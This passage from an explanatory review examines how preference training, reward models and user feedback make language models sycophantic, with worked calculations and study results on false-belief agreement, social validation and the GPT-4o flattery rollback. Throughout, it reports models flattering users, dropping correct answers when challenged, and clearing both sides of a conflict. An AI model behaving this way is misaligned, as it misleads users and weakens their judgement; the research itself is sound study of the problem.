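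This result is weaker evidence about false beliefs than it appears. GPT-4 judged agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs" as a single category, and an assistant should match some of these. If a user says she is vegetarian, for example, a lentil recipe is a better answer than a chicken recipe. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for following instructions. The regression also controls for truthfulness only as far as GPT-4 could recognise it.

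In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that chameleons change colour to blend into any background, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comment. They compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the persuasive wrong answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive wrong answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time.

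The 95% figure probably reflects detail as much as agreement, since one answer gave reasons and the other only contradicted the user. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but it still favours the wrong answers, because each was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 candidates. The researchers also ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave each misconception of being true, and they acknowledge that a few of the statements may be true. The 45% therefore comes from a demanding test and is not a reward model's typical error rate.

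Five crowd-workers compared each pair of answers, one an explained correction and the other a persuasive wrong answer. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowd-workers had not stated the beliefs themselves and could not look anything up. A rater who shared the user's misconception would pick the agreeing answer without any wish to please the user. Researchers could test whether raters prefer agreement or share the misconception by showing them the same two answers after a user states the truth or only asks a question. The raters' choices should change with what the user said only if they prefer agreement.

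The last part of the study tested whether optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model made the policy more sycophantic, and the results were mixed. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to give overly positive feedback on arguments the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers made it less likely to repeat the mistake about the poem or to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

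The researchers also had the reward model choose among answers from a policy they had told to be sycophantic. Even with 4,096 answers to choose from, it picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have done so for only about 25%, because the policy had produced a truthful answer to the rest.

### How a small preference grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training should increase agreement with false beliefs. For the simplest case, suppose that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.41. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same score, all correcting answers have the same lower score, and the policy initially agrees with 20% of false beliefs.

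As in the card-task calculation, the ideal policy reweights the initial policy's answers, here by a factor of $e^{sr}$, where $r$ is an answer's score and $s$, the optimisation strength, is 1 divided by the penalty weight $\beta$. With a strength of 5, the odds of agreement become

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^5 \approx 0.25 \times 7.6 \approx 1.9,$$

so the policy agrees about 65% of the time. A modest majority among raters has more than tripled the rate of agreement.

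The outcome is sensitive to all three numbers. At a strength of 1 the policy would agree 27% of the time, and at a strength of 10 it would agree 94% of the time. With the strength back at 5, a 56–44 split among raters, the largest effect in the regression on HH-RLHF, would raise agreement from 20% to about 45%. A policy that started by agreeing with only 1% of false beliefs would reach only 7%, even with the 60–40 split.

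In this example, best-of-N instead picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one is among the N draws, which happens 67% of the time with five draws and 97% with sixteen. A split of 51 to 49 would have the same effect as 60 to 40.

Real scores vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones. For that general case, Shapira and colleagues proved that the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\; e^{sr})}{\text{average of } e^{sr}},$$

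where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and both the covariance and the average run over answers from the initial policy. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{sr}$ than correcting ones. Training then increases agreement, and otherwise it doesn't. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, in which an answer's rank among the policy's answers takes the place of its exponential weight.

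When optimisation is weak, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1 + sr$, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When optimisation is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. In a case adapted from the paper's appendix, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 3. A policy that starts at 20% agreement rises to 26% at a strength of 1 but falls to 8% at a strength of 2, because by then most of its answers are excellent corrections. A test result at one strength may therefore not hold at another.

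### From raters' choices to the score gap

Shapira and colleagues then asked what in the labels produces a higher average score for agreement. Two agreeing answers, compared with each other, reveal nothing about whether raters like agreement. The pairs that matter set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. For each such pair, one takes the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, and then averages over pairs:

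$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}$$

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B$ equals the difference in average score between agreeing and correcting answers. When the fit is imperfect, the difference is at least $B$ minus an allowance for the error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted probabilities are off by an average of 2 percentage points, the allowance is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. A tilt of $B = 0.41$ would then guarantee a biased reward, but an average error of 4 points would raise the allowance to 0.44 and remove the guarantee.

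One might expect the reward to favour agreement whenever most raters do. This is not always so, because log-odds give great weight to near-unanimous choices. Suppose that nine tenths of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are

$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09,$$

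so agreeing answers have the lower average score.

This gives less protection than it seems to. By the covariance rule, a policy that starts at 20% agreement in this example agrees less often only while the strength is below about 0.1. At a strength of 5, it agrees 63% of the time, almost as often as if there had been no absurd answers, because the policy learns to stop giving the absurd answers but keeps giving the plausible ones. The average tilt is therefore a guide only to the first small steps of training, and the plausible agreeing answers are worth counting separately when auditing preference data.

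### Measuring the tilt in reward models

To find out how common such a tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from tests Sharma's team had published, in which a user suggests an answer or doubts a correct one. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback.

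Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so corrections scored higher on most prompts. This may help explain why best-of-N reduced some kinds of sycophancy in the Claude 2 experiment, since the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts.

The researchers next split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts with a positive tilt and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This is not very surprising, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But it does show that a tilt measured on answers one model wrote to order also predicts how best-of-N affects agreement in another model's ordinary answers. The researchers also found more sycophancy in an existing model after reinforcement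 learning than before it, but that comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

The meaning of the 30–40% figure is somewhat uncertain. An instruction to support the user may also make answers warmer, more confident or shorter, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. In some of their prompts the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, so a positive tilt does not always reward an error. They also did not ask people to compare the answers, so the step from labels to reward relies on the theorems.

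*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test in which a user suggests an answer and the reward model scores two replies that are identical except for the answer they name, which removes most of the problem with style. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a reward model that had been right switched to the user's wrong suggestion. The second figure in each cell is the rate after an attempted repair, which removed from the model's internal activity a direction that separates agreement from disagreement.

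| Reward model | School maths | MMLU (exam questions) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 → 78.5 | 55.3 → 56.9 | 58.4 → 57.6 | 68.7 → 64.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 → 42.2 | 34.6 → 35.9 | 33.6 → 31.0 | 54.5 → 30.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 → 22.3 | 21.9 → 19.4 | 19.5 → 15.3 | 36.5 → 16.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 → 88.7 | 50.0 → 36.2 | 26.5 → 23.2 | 55.4 → 52.4 |
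| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 → 46.9 | 23.9 → 22.3 | 11.7 → 11.0 | 30.5 → 17.7 |

The rates range from 12% to 87%, and every model switched more often on school maths than on MMLU. The repair helped all five models on BigBench but made the AllenAI model significantly worse on maths, so a developer who tested the repair only on BigBench would have missed the harm.

These differences look like a domain-specific bias, but a reward model might switch more often on maths because it was less sure of the right answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these two possibilities for language models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far the model favours its own answer over the user's in log-odds (the lead) and how much the user's suggestion reduces that lead (the push). The model can switch to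 the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Within each model, the push varied by a factor of two or three at most between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold. So how often a model switched depended mostly on how sure it had been. If reward models work the same way, the high rates on maths may come from small leads, since a bare number without any working gives a reward model little to judge. A bias specific to maths would appear as a larger push at the same lead, which the table cannot show.

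Yao and colleagues also ran a control in which the prompt mentioned an answer without endorsing it, as in "One of the listed options is B." On MMLU, this produced between half and all of the shift toward that answer that came from a statement by a professor in the subject. A matched pair that differs only in whether it repeats the user's answer therefore mixes deference with the effect of seeing that answer in the prompt, so tests of reward models need the same control.

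### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. In general, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{\text{average of } e^{sr} \text{ among agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{sr} \text{ among correcting answers}}\right).$$

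This penalty gives the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the initial one, so it interferes as little as possible with whatever else the reward model has learned. Setting a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. The penalty is meant only to keep training from increasing agreement, so a policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would continue to do so.

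Agreement is hard to detect because people often imply a belief instead of stating it, and an answer can support the belief by leaving things out. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training will produce answers that agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty formula also requires knowing that the belief is false, since otherwise it would penalize answers that correctly agree with the user. But reliably telling true beliefs from false ones is already much of the problem.

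The proof covers ideal training, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. No one has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

Another approach would be to change who labels the answers. Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief. The second reason should matter most when people label answers to prompts they wrote themselves, because the rater is then the user who holds the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent raters would, but nobody has tested this. In a fairly simple test, each prompt's author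 and an independent rater would judge the same pairs of answers, and researchers would compare their average log-odds of favouring agreement.

If the conjecture is right, users' feedback on their own chats is a riskier source of labels than paid raters' judgments. Independent raters would not remove the bias entirely, because many misconceptions are widespread and the raters may share them. Letting raters check facts, which the crowd-workers in the 2023 study could not do, addresses this shared error.

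### A rise in sycophancy from neutral data

All of this assumes that sycophancy comes from labels that favour agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case in which one form of sycophancy rose even though the labels disfavoured agreement.

One study tested OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions, on 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. A user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a flat claim that it was wrong, without offering an alternative. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization and 32% of the time afterwards.

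Hardly any of the training data resembled this test. Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found no case in which an answer gave in to a user's mistaken objection. They also had a language model check all 259,786 pairs for agreement with the user. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when exactly one endorsed a true belief. By the reasoning of Shapira and colleagues, labels this good should have made the model less willing to agree with errors.

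The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, the developers took every preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and every rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the larger model gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Direct preference optimization makes the trained model more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones. If each side comes from a single model, the change can include habits that never appear in the answers.

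To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 new models with different pairs of sources. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The model trained with the original Qwen pair abandoned more than a third of its correct answers when challenged. Reversing the pair cut this to less than 1%, but also reduced the model's accuracy on the full set of exam questions from 56% to 39%.

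Larger models were often more sycophantic in this study, so the effect could in principle come from imitating a larger model. The two OLMo 2 models provide evidence against that, because the smaller one was more sycophantic (46% against 27%) and training that preferred its answers led to more sycophancy. The difference was modest, with a rate of 18% after that training and 12% after training that preferred the larger model's answers. The 12% rate was about the same as before training.

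The contrast between preferred and rejected answers also mattered. Six other training methods that use this contrast raised sycophancy at least as much as direct preference optimization did, while imitating only the preferred answers raised it less than half as much. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect, and training on a random 75,000 examples from the Qwen pair produced the full effect. An auditor looking for sycophantic examples in the data would have found none to remove.

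The study used no human raters. The pairing of models or a GPT judge decided which answers to prefer, so the study doesn't show that human labels are harmless. People could pass on the same kind of signal if they usually preferred the answers of a model that also gave in easily. They might prefer those answers for good reasons, such as clearer explanations, and make no mistakes about false beliefs. But human comparisons usually draw on several models, and variety seems to weaken the effect. The half of the OLMo data that came from 23 models and a GPT judge raised the rate only to 21%.

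The result also applies better to a user who expresses doubt than to one who states a false belief. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% afterwards, so the rate could hardly have risen. Tülu 3, another open model, started lower. Training it on the Qwen pair raised the rate from 11% to 27% when the user only expressed doubt, but lowered it from 71% to 60% when the user named a wrong answer.

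Yao and colleagues found a similar division when they compared 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training changed the size of these effects, but their direction stayed the same in 196 of 200 comparisons. The tendency to give in to an objection that offered no reasons developed mostly in later training. The base models they could test usually kept their answers, while every later version abandoned its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty.

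Preference training can increase or reduce a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it. Blank and colleagues measured the same fall, from 11% to 7%. In OLMo 2, however, the tendency grew at every stage. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

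These results suggest that much of the agreement with a false belief stated in the prompt is present before any rater compares two answers. In the worked example, this is the 20% agreement rate at the start of training. Biased labels can multiply that rate, but a reward model that starts from a base model that defers in the same way might favour agreement even if its labels were perfect.

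## Protecting the user's self-image in personal advice

Suppose a user wants to take back the car she promised her sister. She hasn't stated a false belief, so checking facts can't settle which answer is better. But an answer can fail her by sparing her feelings when she needs to hear that she would be letting her sister down. Raters have an ordinary social reason to like an answer that spares her feelings.

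### Face, and how ELEPHANT measures it

In a 1955 essay, the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "face" for the favourable image of themselves that people present to others and want others to accept. He argued that people have a duty to protect each other's face as well as their own. Someone who can watch another person's humiliation unmoved seems heartless, so people overlook slips, soften criticism and help each other avoid embarrassment. Later work on politeness distinguished positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish for freedom from interference and correction.

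A rater who habitually protects people's self-image may choose the gentler of two answers even when her instructions ask for the more useful one. The evidence in this domain is hard to interpret because the gentler answer is sometimes also the more useful one.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, turned face into a test of language models. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, and they measure four forms of it. In the example of the car, these would be:

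- Validation: the answer tells the user that her feelings are completely understandable.
- Indirectness: the answer hedges, or lists things she might consider, without clear guidance.
- Accepted framing: the answer adopts her assumptions, for example that her sister can easily manage without the car.
- Moral endorsement: the model tells the user that she is not in the wrong, and tells her sister the same when the sister describes the quarrel.

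The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether an answer showed validation, indirectness or accepted framing. For each trait, its labels matched those of the majority of three human experts on at least 83% of a sample of 150 answers. The researchers then gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered in earlier studies. The table shows how often each trait appeared.

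| Trait | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted framing | 88% | 60% |

The human answers are not an ideal to aim for. When a married woman with a baby asked how to be more confident about making friends, the human reply only recommended a mother-and-baby group. Longer answers have more room for a reassuring sentence, which may explain part of the gap.

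The researchers therefore added cases where affirming the user is harder to defend. They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. In all of these posts, readers had blamed the poster. Models protected the poster's self-image 46 percentage points more often than the top human comments did. The models also failed to challenge 86% of unsupported assumptions in a set of 3,777 statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

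To measure moral endorsement, the researchers had GPT-4o retell 1,591 conflicts from the other person's side, all of them cases where Reddit readers had sided with the author. On average, models cleared both parties in 48% of conflicts, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because supporting both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgements. The measure also works whether or not the readers were right.

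But the inconsistency may have little to do with pleasing the user. When the researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of conflicts, down from 40%, and the rates for two Llama models changed by no more than 4 percentage points. These models seem to have favored whichever side's account they read.

### Preferred and rejected answers

Cheng and colleagues looked for the same traits in four preference datasets. They took a total of 1,445 requests for advice from LMSYS, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and 10,000 random pairs of answers from HH-RLHF.

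| Trait | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepted framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Validation and indirectness were significantly more common in preferred answers, but accepted framing was not. The differences are small. Validation appeared in 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair validate the user independently of each other, these rates mean that a validating answer beats a non-validating one about 55% of the time, a reward gap of 0.22. Two answers to the same request are probably more alike than this assumes, which would make the true gap somewhat larger.

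The ratings in UltraFeedback come from a language model, so not all of this preference is human. The comparison also does not control for other differences between the answers, such as length or accuracy.

An experiment did show that preference labels can control these traits in a trained model. It used direct preference optimization to train Llama 3 8B on pairs in which one answer validated the user and the other did not, with the preferred answer being the one that matched what the human adviser had done. Before training, the model validated users 59 points more often than people did; afterwards, it did so 12 points less often. Similar training took indirectness from 73 points above the human rate to 4 points below it, but hardly changed how often the model accepted the user's framing. Because the trait decided every label in this training data, the experiment does not show how much an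 ordinary 55–45 split contributes to a policy's validation of users.

### When the user is right

Telling a user she has a point is a mistake only if her claim has no merit. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded agreement by whether the user's claim had merit.

Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). An answer that doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as inappropriate agreement. In one example, a user's daughter fell ill after a landlord ignored black mould, and the user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. The good and bad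 answers are equally sympathetic, but the bad one goes along with the plan, while the good one separates an honest review from a fake one.

The researchers applied the grader to about 42,000 examples from three datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, vote between answers from two models. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers split these choices into pairs. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

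| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The researchers found that the margin was much more uneven across kinds of claim than it should be if raters simply liked agreement. In that case, it should be positive for every kind, including invalid claims.

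| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
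| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own self | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Raters also favoured agreement more when the user sounded defensive. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin in favour of agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. American participants in Community Alignment favoured agreement with users' invalid factual claims (+10.1) but disfavoured it for users' contested claims about themselves (−14.2).

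Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure toward agreement depends on the claim, the user and the instructions to raters, and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They suggest that the three projects put people in different roles. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may choose the answer she personally likes, while someone working on a project about diverse values may think harder about what an answer endorses. But the answers also differed between projects. Seven in ten pairs in Community Alignment were equally agreeable, so its raters had fewer chances to show a preference.

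The pressure toward agreement is clearly not uniform, but it is less clear that it is weak. Pairs whose answers are equally agreeable shrink the overall margin but give no evidence of whether raters prefer agreement. When the two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena did differ, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. When exactly one answer in HH-RLHF agreed inappropriately, that answer won 58% of the time (it won in 8.8% of all pairs and lost in 6.4%). The figure was 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. A 58–42 split is close to the 60–40 split that more than tripled agreement in the earlier worked example. But these figures don't control for quality, so some of the agreeing answers may have won because they were clearer or more detailed.

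The description "strongest where agreement is appropriate" also fits personal advice rather badly. In HH-RLHF and on Chatbot Arena, the margin for contested moral claims was at least as large as for valid factual ones. The largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena. However, the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, so this one may be small, and with only 100 the sampling error would be about 14 points either way.

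Grader errors probably make the margins look smaller than they are. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of nearly 400 test items, but its judgements of which of two answers was more agreeable often differed from those of two other language models. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.29 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall margin was still positive in every dataset with all three graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not extend to advice for which no reference judgement exists, so it covers only part of this domain.

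A reward model could learn to defer to users even from raters who choose well. When a user's claim was valid, Chatbot Arena raters rightly preferred an answer that did not strongly challenge it over one that did about three times in four. If most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn the simpler rule that challenging the user is bad. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model on the labels.

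They did train policies, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and courtesy, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B once on that rubric and once on a rubric that prioritised the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the policies agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts under the first kind of rubric and 36.9% under the second. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.1 after 250, and by the end the first kind of rubric led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values.

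This is direct evidence that a reward can pass a preference for agreement on to a policy and that longer training strengthens it. The effect was small, though, even for values the researchers had picked to produce it, and 20 random values had effects in both directions.

Agreement can also rise without any training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt made 14 models agree inappropriately 7 points more often on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A model may therefore flatter users more in a chat system that remembers them than in a test without memory, and an observer could mistake the difference for an effect of preference training.

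### Users as judges of their own advice

People who judge advice about their own conduct have more at stake than a paid rater who reads about a stranger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, who either imagined themselves in a described conflict or talked to a model about a real one of their own. Even one exchange with a sycophantic model left them more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the conflict. They still trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it.

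In two of the experiments in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers higher in quality and were more likely to say they would return to it. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may explain why the advice discouraged people from making up.

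If a developer used such ratings as labels, the reward would favour advice that made users less likely to settle their quarrels. However, the participants judged the advice as parties to a real or imagined conflict, not as outside raters.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. ChatGPT users soon complained about flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In *expanding on sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined this signal with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. The company also said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, in a passage quoted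 in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and that a reward trained on votes scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. With a 20% weight on votes, the frank answer leads by

$$0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.12.$$

With a 40% weight, the flattering answer scores 0.16 higher overall, even though the primary reward is still higher for the frank answer by the same margin as before.

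OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the case, testers looked at tone and style but had no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly "off". The offline evaluations showed no problem, and the company went ahead because of good results from A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new model. But the A/B tests measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

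The case is good evidence that users' approval can make a widely used system more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once. It offers little evidence that paid raters have the same effect, because users choose whether to vote and usually judge a single answer in their own conversation, whereas paid raters compare answers under instructions. If anything, OpenAI's explanation suggests that its older reward models had been limiting sycophancy. Those models may have relied on written rules and automatic checks as well as on raters, so this effect can't be attributed to paid raters alone.

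### Which subjects draw the most flattery

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

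In some conversations about spirituality, Claude played a fortune teller and went along with the predictions users hoped for. Raters might reasonably see this as doing what the user asked. ThePrint reports that Anthropic prioritized relationships because they come up three times as often as spirituality, and so account for nearly twice as many sycophantic conversations.

Anthropic then prepared new training data on relationship guidance, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in that domain half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in other domains, so it does not seem to be a separate habit in each one.

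These figures describe the policy's behavior but don't show why it differs between subjects. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT study, found that both people and models offered more emotional validation on questions about romantic relationships than on other personal topics. A model could therefore have learned the difference from human writing before any rater compared its answers. Uncertainty could also contribute, since relationship questions rarely have a firm answer, and on factual questions models gave way to users most often when they had been least sure.

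### Warmth without deference

A gentle answer can still tell the user that she is wrong. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual measures of social sycophancy penalize such answers. The paper borrows the concept of conversational receptiveness from social psychology, which means showing that one has thought about another person's view while remaining willing to disagree with it. "I can see why you want the car, but your sister is counting on it" is receptive and does not give in, yet ELEPHANT could count its first half as validation.

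To test this, Isley and colleagues took Reddit comments that blamed the poster and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them in more receptive language without changing the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on a combination of ELEPHANT's measures and a positivity measure from Sharma's team.

They then showed 200 people pairs of replies that blamed the author, each pairing an original reply with a more receptive version. Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point quality scale and expected the author to be more likely to listen to those versions. The preference was slightly stronger, at 1.66 points, when the participant also blamed the author, so it did not come from sympathy with the author. For model-written replies, which were already fairly receptive, participants rated the more receptive versions only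 0.13 points higher.

These participants did almost the same job as paid raters, since they compared two answers to a stranger's problem. Both answers gave the same verdict, so the participants were choosing warmth rather than leniency. Many raters who chose the validating answers in ELEPHANT's preference data may have had the same good reason. Those data fit this reading, since preferred answers were more validating and less direct, which are mostly differences in tone, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions.

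Accepted framing is hard to measure, though, and an unreliable judge could hide a real difference. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a small study of romantic advice, found that one automated judge reported accepted framing up to 50 percentage points more often than human scorers did. The large margin for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is also hard to explain by a preference for good manners alone.

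*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) separates these reactions differently. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rated the chatbot. Their ratings showed three components of perceived sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the two studies that used the final scale, readers who found a chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust but was correlated with perceived empathy (0.34 in both studies).

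These readers disliked open flattery, and uncritical agreement did not affect their trust. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants judged advice about a conflict of their own or one they imagined as their own, and they trusted sycophantic models more. This contrast supports using independent raters, although the two projects used different conversations and measures. Independent raters whose instructions ask for empathy might still reward uncritical agreement as a sign of it.

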